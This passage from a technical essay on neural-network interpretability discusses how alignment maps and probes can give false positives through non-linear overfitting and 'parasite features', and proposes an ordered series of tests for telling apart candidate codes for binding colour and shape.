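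In the magnitude intervention, Csordás and colleagues learned only one vector for each token and a simple formula for the scale at each position, so the intervention has little capacity to add a mechanism the network doesn't use. It also works on the largest networks, where intervening on separate linear subspaces works at least as well, so its success alone doesn't show that a network has no linear code. The evidence against a linear code comes from the small networks, where only the magnitude intervention succeeds. To check that the search for linear subspaces doesn't fail on all small networks, Csordás and colleagues ran it on equally small ones that solve the copying task without feeding each output back in as the next input, and it succeeded.

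### Why an unrestricted map proves nothing

The obvious response to such cases is to let the alignment map be non-linear. But a non-linear map can itself do the computing that the researcher wants to attribute to the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example based on the task with two equalities. Imagine a circuit that stores two bits:

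- d₁, which is 1 if the first two objects are equal
- d₂, which is 1 if the final answer is "yes"

The circuit has no separate bit for the second equality. But that equality holds exactly when d₁ and d₂ are the same, so a researcher can define a new bit e that is 1 when they match. The map from (d₁, d₂) to (d₁, e) is invertible. If d₁ and d₂ are both 1 and she sets e to 0, the inverse map changes d₂ to 0, and the answer changes to "no", as it should if the second equality had become false. Every other swap also works. The circuit therefore passes the test for a variable that the map computed. No linear map could have done this, because e is the negation of an XOR.

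Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible in general. If the map can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
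- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Under the second, every input has its own activation, so an unrestricted map can identify the input and compute any variable from it. A swap can then create a combination of values that no real input has. The map can send that combination to an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training can find it or that it will work on new inputs.

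### Random networks that pass the test

Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, using invertible neural networks of various sizes. They began with the two-equalities task and a three-layer network. With rotations, the accuracy for the equalities fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests they are harder to isolate there. With a non-linear map, accuracy was near perfect in all three layers, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared.

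Sutter, Minder and colleagues then ran the test on networks with random weights, which can't do the task, so the theorem's last condition doesn't hold. The most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. But for an algorithm that simply stores the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% even in the trained network. They think their maps were too small for that case.

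The second task was indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should answer "Juana". The hypothesised variable records which of the two names is repeated as the giver. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a non-linear map reached 100% at every size when the models had random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

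The largest model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step, including step zero. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

These maps had passed on held-out texts, the usual protection against overfitting, but their accuracy was low when the training and test texts used different names. The maps had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general way of finding the variable. Holding out the values a variable depends on, such as names, is therefore a much harder test than holding out texts.

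A search limited to linear maps would miss a non-linear code like the one in the small recurrent networks, while a search with unrestricted maps would find any algorithm in almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of flexibility between these extremes, and they compare the problem to the unresolved debate about how powerful a probe should be. The magnitude intervention suggests one way to reduce the problem in practice. Csordás and colleagues first derived a specific non-linear form from the gates, then fitted only the token vectors and the formula for their scale.

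Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map aligns the two, because the map gives control over the output. But they don't think every such alignment is an explanation. On their view, a good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to fit the map, and complicated maps are unlikely to do this if they don't reflect how the network works.

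### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove all false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which an English language model chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. The subject's gender makes no difference to the verb. Adding a neuron that is negative for masculine subjects and positive for feminine ones, but has no outgoing connections, does not change the model's behaviour.

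To put numbers on this, let g be the value of the new neuron, −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Let n be the activation along the model's number direction, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both subjects are singular, so their activations (g, n) are

- man: (−2, −1)
- woman: (2, −1)

A researcher tests the false hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs by swapping the component along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2. Copying this component from "woman" into "man" adds (2, 2), which moves "man" from (−2, −1) to (0, 1). Since n is now positive, the model continues with "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never connects the two. The swap changed the number direction based on a difference in the gender neuron.

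Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, to a steering direction, which changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always join the two if the groups of inputs are far enough apart and each group is compact enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

In the example, a rotation reads and writes along the same vector, so it can pass on at most half of the difference in gender if the two directions are perpendicular. A general linear map can read along one vector and write along another, for example by reading g + n/c and adding c times the result to n. If c is large, even a weak trace of gender would be enough to change the verb.

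The definition requires the two directions to operate independently in the model, which is hard to state exactly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer two conditions that they believe are generally sufficient, though neither is necessary:

- Data-level independence: the directions concern unrelated properties, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, which a competent model should process separately.
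- Subspace-level independence: moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the point on the steering direction at which the output changes.

The first depends on the researcher's knowledge of the task, and the second can be measured.

### Agreement and addition

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasites in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the activation, applied a general linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and then swapped one of the two.

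The first experiment tested the gender-and-number hypothesis on Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. On held-out sentences, the learned map strongly changed the relative probabilities of singular and plural verbs. Rotations alone had a weaker but noticeable effect. The hypothesis is implausible, so the result mainly shows that a false hypothesis can pass the test.

The second experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B stores a plausible variable when it adds two-digit numbers, namely whether the ones digits produce a carry. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none. Replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in an earlier benchmark, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded with high accuracy.

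Sutter, Yao and colleagues give several reasons to think that this is also a parasite. They moved activations to every point of the two-dimensional plane that the map found and recorded how the answer changed. Inputs with a carry were separated from inputs without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the variable, the inputs lay in the regions that produce their own outputs, and a single direction could both separate the inputs and change the answer.

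Perpendicular directions are not conclusive by themselves, because a later layer could read the carry from one direction and write its effect to another. If so, removing the plane should make addition less accurate. Removing it lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The plane therefore seems to contribute little, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The carry signal could also be used to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no carrying algorithm would do.

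A parasite doesn't show that the hypothesised variable is absent. Llama may still store the carry in a form that these maps can't isolate.

### The earlier illusion and the reply to it

Makelov, Lange and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024. It also combines two directions, but one separates the inputs without affecting the output, and the other is dormant, meaning it hardly varies on normal inputs but would change the output if activated. A swap along a direction between them uses the first to activate the second. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues considered such a result unfaithful because it relies on the null space, the part of the activation that has no effect on the output.

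Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that using the null space isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose a network writes a variable along (1, 1), and later layers read only the first coordinate. The second coordinate separates the inputs but has no effect, so it counts as the null-space direction. Swapping along (1, 1) still copies exactly what the network wrote, so a faithful representation can have a component in the null space.

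In this example, the first coordinate also varies with the variable during normal operation, whereas in the illusion it doesn't, because that direction is dormant. This suggests checking whether the activation along the steering direction already differs between the two groups of inputs before any intervention. Parasite features also fail this check, though less obviously, because the number direction is active in normal text but doesn't differ between "man" and "woman".

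For the same reason, looking for strange activations can be a hard way to detect parasites. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes interventions that change only the null space, which are harmless, from those that activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. A parasitic swap may produce an activation that is ordinary for other inputs, such as sentences with plural subjects.

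### Does any pretrained language model use a non-linear variable?

The small recurrent networks show that a trained network can use a code with no separate linear subspaces. Researchers dispute whether this happens in pretrained language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in August 2025 that there was no known example of a non-linear representation realising a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A later revision of their paper, which cites work from 2026, keeps the sentence. *Parasite Features* refers to growing evidence of representations that "may exceed the Linear Representation Hypothesis". The evidence it cites includes three papers from 2026, all on Llama-3.1-8B.

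In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The most likely answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Across days, months, letters and ages, the model's outputs strayed on average 2.8 times further from its normal outputs along the straight line than along the curve.

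They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, which is good evidence that the shape matters for behaviour. However, both kinds of path start and end at the same activations, and the curve lies in a 64-dimensional linear subspace. The experiment shows that the points between two values are not on a straight line, but it doesn't test whether swapping the whole subspace would fail.

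Bhalla and colleagues found similar curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures, days and colours, and moving between values changed the outputs smoothly. They model the activation as a sum of these shapes, each of which lies inside a linear subspace, apart from a constant shift. This contradicts the idea that every concept has a single direction. But a linear swap could still isolate each concept if the subspaces are separate enough.

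*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, and its result favours linear variables. The researchers asked a model questions such as which month comes six months after August. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they used linear distributed alignment search to isolate the starting month and the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after that part, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer became available in its own subspace.

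The model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and later converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it answers such questions correctly on its own. Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. They had learned the subspaces separately on each task, so these swaps between tasks are a demanding test of the maps.

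The model represents the sum itself by its position on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. As with the days of the week, linear probes can read the coordinates on each circle. When Feucht and colleagues used these coordinates to change the sum, they had to scale them up tenfold, so later layers may also read something other than the circles. There is a circle of months at the token for the starting month, but inferring the algorithm from it would have led to the wrong conclusion. At the last token, a circle for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

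Much of the disagreement therefore comes from different uses of the word "non-linear". All three papers give evidence that concepts are not each represented by one straight direction. None of them identifies a variable that the model uses but that no linear subspace can isolate. Csordás and colleagues found such variables in their smallest networks, and Geiger, Harding and Icard had the same kind in mind. The carry in Llama's addition is a candidate, because rotations fail to find it. But the only map reported to find it appears to give a false positive, and the model may add numbers without storing a carry.

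## The tests in order, worked through on one small example

The results of each method so far have more than one possible explanation. Running the tests in a fixed order removes much of this ambiguity, and two pictures are enough to show how.

Scene A contains a red square and a blue circle. Scene B contains a red circle and a blue square. Both scenes have the same four features, and the probe has to distinguish them.

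### Four codes for two scenes

**Code 1 is a sum of features.** It has one coordinate each for red, blue, square and circle, so both scenes become (1, 1, 1, 1). Every probe therefore scores 50%, which is chance.

**Code 2** uses flattened outer products, whose four coordinates stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. Scene A is (1, 0, 0, 1) and scene B is (0, 1, 1, 0). The score "first coordinate minus 0.5" is positive for A and negative for B, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly.

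**Code 3** puts the two objects in two slots in random order, so each scene has two arrangements. The activation is (c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂), where c is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle.

**Code 4, the same slots plus one untrained unit.** The extra coordinate is ReLU(c₁ + s₁), with weights that nobody trained.

| Scene | Object in slot 1 | (c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂) | c₁s₁ | ReLU(c₁ + s₁) | 2ReLU(c₁ + s₁) − (c₁ + s₁) − 1 |
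|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red square | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A | blue circle | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | red circle | (1, −1, −1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | blue square | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If we write the label as 1 for A and −1 for B, the label equals c₁s₁. Under code 3, every coordinate averages zero in both scenes, so logistic regression returns zero weights and outputs 50% for every picture. The best linear threshold, such as c₁ + s₁ > 1, classifies three of the four arrangements correctly, or 75%, while the product c₁s₁ classifies all four correctly. Under code 4, the last column is a weighted sum of coordinates plus a constant, and it equals the label in every row. A linear probe is therefore perfect, even though the network learned nothing about the pairing.

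### Tests 1 and 2: state the code, then relabel

Stating the code means writing down what it predicts before training any probe. Code 1 makes the strongest prediction, that A and B have identical activations. Real networks will rarely match this exactly, since Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations. In practice, code 1 means that the differences between A's and B's activations follow no pattern that carries over to new pictures.

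Relabelling checks whether the label is an XOR of two simpler variables, as "black or white" was in OthelloGPT. In this example, we train one probe on the pictures with the red object in slot 1 and another on those with the blue object there. Under code 3, both probes are perfect and their directions are exact opposites, because the label equals s₁ in the first group and −s₁ in the second. Under code 2, the order of the objects doesn't affect the activation, so both probes learn the same direction. Under code 4, the two widest-margin directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, which is still negative enough to reveal the slots.

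This test requires the analyst to know or guess the order. The order is easy to guess if slot 1 is the object on the left, or the one a text mentions first. If the network assigns slots by some other rule, the analyst may never think of the right grouping.

### Tests 3 and 4: matched probes and left-out arrangements

A linear probe on code 3 has five adjustable numbers, four weights and a constant. The readout k·c₁s₁ + b outperforms it with only two, so extra capacity can't explain the gap. But the readout requires knowing in advance which coordinates to multiply. A fairer comparison is with a probe that learns one product of two weighted sums, (p·h)(q·h) + b, which has nine adjustable numbers. A quadratic probe with all the products and linear terms is less informative here, because it can fit any labelling of the four arrangements.

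Linear and product probes distinguish code 3 from codes 2 and 4, but not code 2 from code 4, because a linear probe has perfect accuracy on both.

Leaving out an arrangement does separate them. Suppose the training pictures never have the red square in slot 2, which removes the second row of the table, and the two scenes get equal weight. Under code 2, the missing arrangement of scene A is identical to the other one, so the linear probe gets it right. Under code 3, the probe learns a rule like c₁ + s₁ > 1 and gets the missing arrangement wrong every time. Under code 4, the widest-margin probe has weights proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1, 2) and a threshold of 4. The missing arrangement scores −4, so this probe also gets it wrong. The readout that works in all four rows exists, but training on these three rows doesn't lead the probe to it.

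A probe can fail this test even when the network has learned the conjunction. If we replace the untrained unit with a learned coordinate, k·c₁s₁, which holds the label itself, the widest-margin probe trained on the same three arrangements still gets the fourth wrong unless k is above √3 (about 1.7). At smaller values, the slot coordinates are large enough to cause the error. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same kind of failure with features in superposition, so test 4 is better at confirming code 2 than at ruling out a learned conjunction.

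### Test 5: a copy with random weights

Almost any random unit would work in place of the one in code 4. For a unit ReLU(p·c₁ + q·s₁), the outputs for the two arrangements of scene A add up to |p + q|, and those for scene B add up to |p − q|. These sums differ unless p or q is zero, and when they differ, a linear probe can read the label after subtracting the parts of the output due to c₁ and s₁ alone.

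Accuracy is useless for comparison in an example this small, because a random layer on top of the slots gives 100% whatever the trained network does. Something similar can happen at full size. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) discarded its linear probes as evidence because probes on a randomly initialised copy already scored near the ceiling on every property, and training added less than 0.014.

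The reverse predictivity of Kutluozen and colleagues, here the share of the activation's variance that the label explains, does better:

- Code 2: 100%, because nothing else varies.
- Code 3: 0%, because the label is uncorrelated with every coordinate.
- Code 4: 0.25 of a total variance of 4.75, or about 5%.
- A wide layer of random ReLU units without biases, reading the slots: about 15%, if p and q are independent and normally distributed.

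The share under code 2 is far above what random units give, while the share under code 4 is not. In a real network, many other things vary and all the shares would be much smaller, so we have to compare them with the shares in a random copy of the same network rather than with a fixed number.

### Test 6: shared factors

With two colours and two shapes, the four coordinates of code 2 could be either products of colour and shape vectors or four unrelated directions that the network memorised. No measurement on these two scenes can distinguish these possibilities.

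A third colour is enough if the colour vectors share dimensions. Put red, blue and green in a plane at 120 degrees, so that the three vectors add up to zero. Under a product code, the directions for the three coloured squares must then add up to zero too:

green square = −(red square + blue square)

An analyst who has never seen a green square can predict its direction exactly. If the network had memorised a perpendicular direction for each pair, the prediction would have a cosine similarity of 0 with the true direction. Slot codes also pass a version of this test, because a product probe can combine readings of "green" and "square" from the same slot, both learned on other objects. Testing for shared factors therefore distinguishes composition from memorisation, but not code 2 from codes 3 and 4.

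### Tests 7 and 8: swap, then check the map

To intervene, we need to assume how the later layers produce the output "A" or "B". Suppose they use the label's direction under code 2, and the product c₁s₁ under codes 3 and 4.

Under code 2, adding (−1, 1, 1, −1) to scene A gives exactly scene B, and the answer changes. Under code 3, suppose scene A has the red square in slot 1, and we copy in only the shape coordinates from scene B. If B has the red circle in slot 1, the result is (1, −1, −1, 1), and the answer becomes "B". If B has the blue square in slot 1, the shapes are already the same, and the answer stays "A". At this layer, the network uses one variable for colour and one for shape, and has no variable for the scene. Copying all four coordinates would always give the source scene's answer, but only because it copies the whole scene.

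Under code 4, changing the untrained unit from 2 to 0 in the first row lowers the probe's output from 1 to −3. The probe's prediction is now "B", but the network still outputs "A", because the later layers don't use that unit and respond to code 4 as they would to code 3. If they had been trained to use it, the change would have switched the network's answer. This test therefore checks whether the network uses the code, regardless of where the code came from.

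The last test guards against a map that creates the effect it reports. Add a coordinate n to code 4 that reflects the wording of the question, and let the network answer "A" when c₁s₁ + n is positive. With neutral wording, n is 0 for both scenes. A linear map can read the label from the untrained unit and the slots, then write the difference between source and base into n:

- base A, source B: n becomes −2, the sum is −1, and the answer is "B"
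- base B, source A: n becomes 2, the sum is 1, and the answer is "A"
- same scene: n stays 0, and the answer stays the same

Every swap succeeds, although the network never sends the label through n. This is the kind of parasite feature that Sutter and colleagues describe.

No linear map can do this under code 3. The two arrangements of A add up to zero, and so do the two of B, so the average change in any weighted sum between A and B is zero, and the sum can't lower n for every change from A to B. An accidental linear readout therefore not only inflates a probe's score but also gives an alignment map a signal to use.

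The check is whether the steering coordinate already differs between the scenes before any swap. Under code 2 it does, but under code 4, n does not. A decoy search is also useful. It applies the same family of maps to a variable the network has no reason to use. If the decoy works as well as the real hypothesis, the real result is weak. In an additional experiment, Sutter and colleagues steered a text's sentiment using a variable for whether the text was about food or entertainment.

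### What each code predicts

| Test | 1: sum | 2: products | 3: slots | 4: slots and random unit | Codes it leaves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do A and B differ? | no | yes | yes | yes | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2. A linear probe for each order | 50% | 100%, same direction | 100%, opposite directions | 100%, nearly opposite | 3, 4 |
| 3. Linear probe / product probe | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2, 4 |
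| 4. Linear probe on the left-out arrangement | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3, 4 |
| 5. Label's share of variance above a random layer's? | no | yes | no | no | 1, 3, 4 |
| 6. Can shared parts predict a new pair? | no | yes | yes | yes | 2, 3, 4 |
| 7. What changes the answer? | nothing | label direction | colour or shape coordinates | colour or shape coordinates | 3, 4 |
| 8. Does the steering direction differ before the swap? | none found | yes | none found | no | 1, 3 |

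In test 3, logistic regression gets 50% on code 3, and the best threshold would get 75%. Code 2 needs the third colour for test 6.

Tests 2 and 3 are enough to identify all four codes here. The order matters more in a real network, where the code may not be on the list and the analyst may not know the slots. An analyst who doesn't know the slots can't run tests 2 and 4, and has to rely on the random copy and the interventions to tell code 2 from code 4.

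### A full-scale version

The full-scale design needs a trained model with a code that the experimenter planted and can therefore check. The model could be a small transformer that takes a picture of two objects, passes all its information about the picture through one vector of 512 numbers, and answers questions such as "Is there a red square?"

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to plant a chosen algorithm in a transformer. The model is trained so that swapping activations inside the network has the same effects as the corresponding swaps in the algorithm, and so that parts outside the intended circuit can't affect the output. This determines which variables the model uses, but not necessarily the geometry of the code. A frozen layer that writes the chosen code into the vector would set the geometry too.

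Five models would cover the hypotheses. Four would each use one of the four codes, and the fifth would give every colour–shape pair its own unrelated random direction. In the fourth model, the later layers should have no access to the random units. Whoever runs the tests shouldn't know which model is which.

This example uses the same 64 objects as Huang and colleagues, made from 8 colours and 8 shapes. Each scene contains two objects that differ in both colour and shape, which gives 1,568 scenes, or 784 swapped pairs like A and B. Each colour or shape occurs at most once per scene, so counts can't help a probe, and guessing from the features alone gives exactly 50% accuracy.

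For test 4, each object's linear probe should be trained on pictures where the object, if present, is in slot 1, and then tested on pictures where it is in slot 2. Test 6 leaves 8 of the 64 objects out of training, chosen so that each colour is missing one shape and each shape is missing one colour. If either scene of a swapped pair contains a left-out object, both scenes must be left out of training. Otherwise a probe could learn from the features which of the two never occurs. That leaves 420 swapped pairs for training and 364 for testing.

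The planted colours and shapes should each have vectors in 6 dimensions instead of 8, so that sharing has consequences. The scenes then occupy at most 12 dimensions under the sum, 24 under two slots, 36 under products and 64 under memorised pairs. Overlapping vectors don't spoil the product code. If the two colours in a picture have cosine similarity a and the two shapes b, then scoring each pairing by vᵀ_colour r v_shape, summed over its two objects, puts the true pairing ahead of the swapped one by

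2(1 + ab) − 2(a + b) = 2(1 − a)(1 − b)

This is positive whenever the vectors differ, so without noise the readout always picks the right scene.

To control for the probe's capacity in test 3, one can toss a coin for each swapped pair to decide whether to exchange its two labels, then test the probe on new pictures of the same pairs. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task to binding. In test 5, the probe on the random copy needs its own weight penalty.

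These results would count against each hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Sum of features | Any probe picks the right scene in clearly more than half of the unseen swapped pairs |
| Products | Linear probes stay near 50% while product probes succeed, or shared parts fail on the left-out objects |
| Slots | Probes for the two orders point the same way, or one linear direction carries the source's pairing in every swap |
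| By-product of random weights | The pairing takes up clearly more variance than in the random copy |
| Memorised pairs | Shared parts predict the left-out objects, or the pair directions fit into 36 dimensions |

If each of the 364 test pairs counts once, the standard error at chance is 2.6 percentage points, so a score below about 55% shouldn't count as success. The pairs share objects and aren't fully independent, so it makes sense to repeat the split with other left-out objects. Varying the number of colours and shapes would also be sensible. Huang and colleagues varied each from 1 to 7 for CLIP and found that the share of binding information in its image vector fell as the scenes became more complex.

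The same five models would test dictionaries. An ideal SAE should return 16 latents for the sum, 32 for the slots, and 64 for both products and memorised pairs, so counting latents can't distinguish products from memorised pairs. Reconstruction is a poor measure of success. *SynthSAEBench* found that one flexible design, the matching pursuit SAE, improved its reconstruction by exploiting superposition noise without learning the true features.

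The dictionary tests need two baselines. The first is an SAE with its directions fixed at random values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, constrained baselines of this kind scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The second is an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recommend using this baseline routinely in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

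### Which steps researchers have carried out

Researchers have published a version of each test, but no one appears to have run the whole sequence on one model, with or without a planted code. In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas called for researchers to try feature-finding methods on synthetic versions of these codes.

| Test | Published version | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the code | Wattenberg and Viégas list the candidates | Fixing the predictions for every later test in advance |
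| 2. Relabel | "Mine" and "yours" in OthelloGPT | Grouping pictures by slot order |
| 3. Matched probes | Huang and colleagues, though without matching the probes' capacity | Random labels within swapped pairs |
| 4. Left-out combinations | Barin-Pacela and colleagues on synthetic activations; Kutluozen and colleagues on image benchmarks | Moving an object to a slot it never had in training |
| 5. Random copy | Kutluozen and colleagues on positions and other image factors | The pairing's share of variance |
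| 6. Shared factors | Shared weights in Huang and colleagues; *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* | Predicting the directions of left-out objects |
| 7. Interventions | Geiger and colleagues on equality; identifier swaps in language models | Swapping colour or shape alone within one vector |
| 8. Parasite check | Sutter and colleagues on agreement and addition | The same check for a binding variable |
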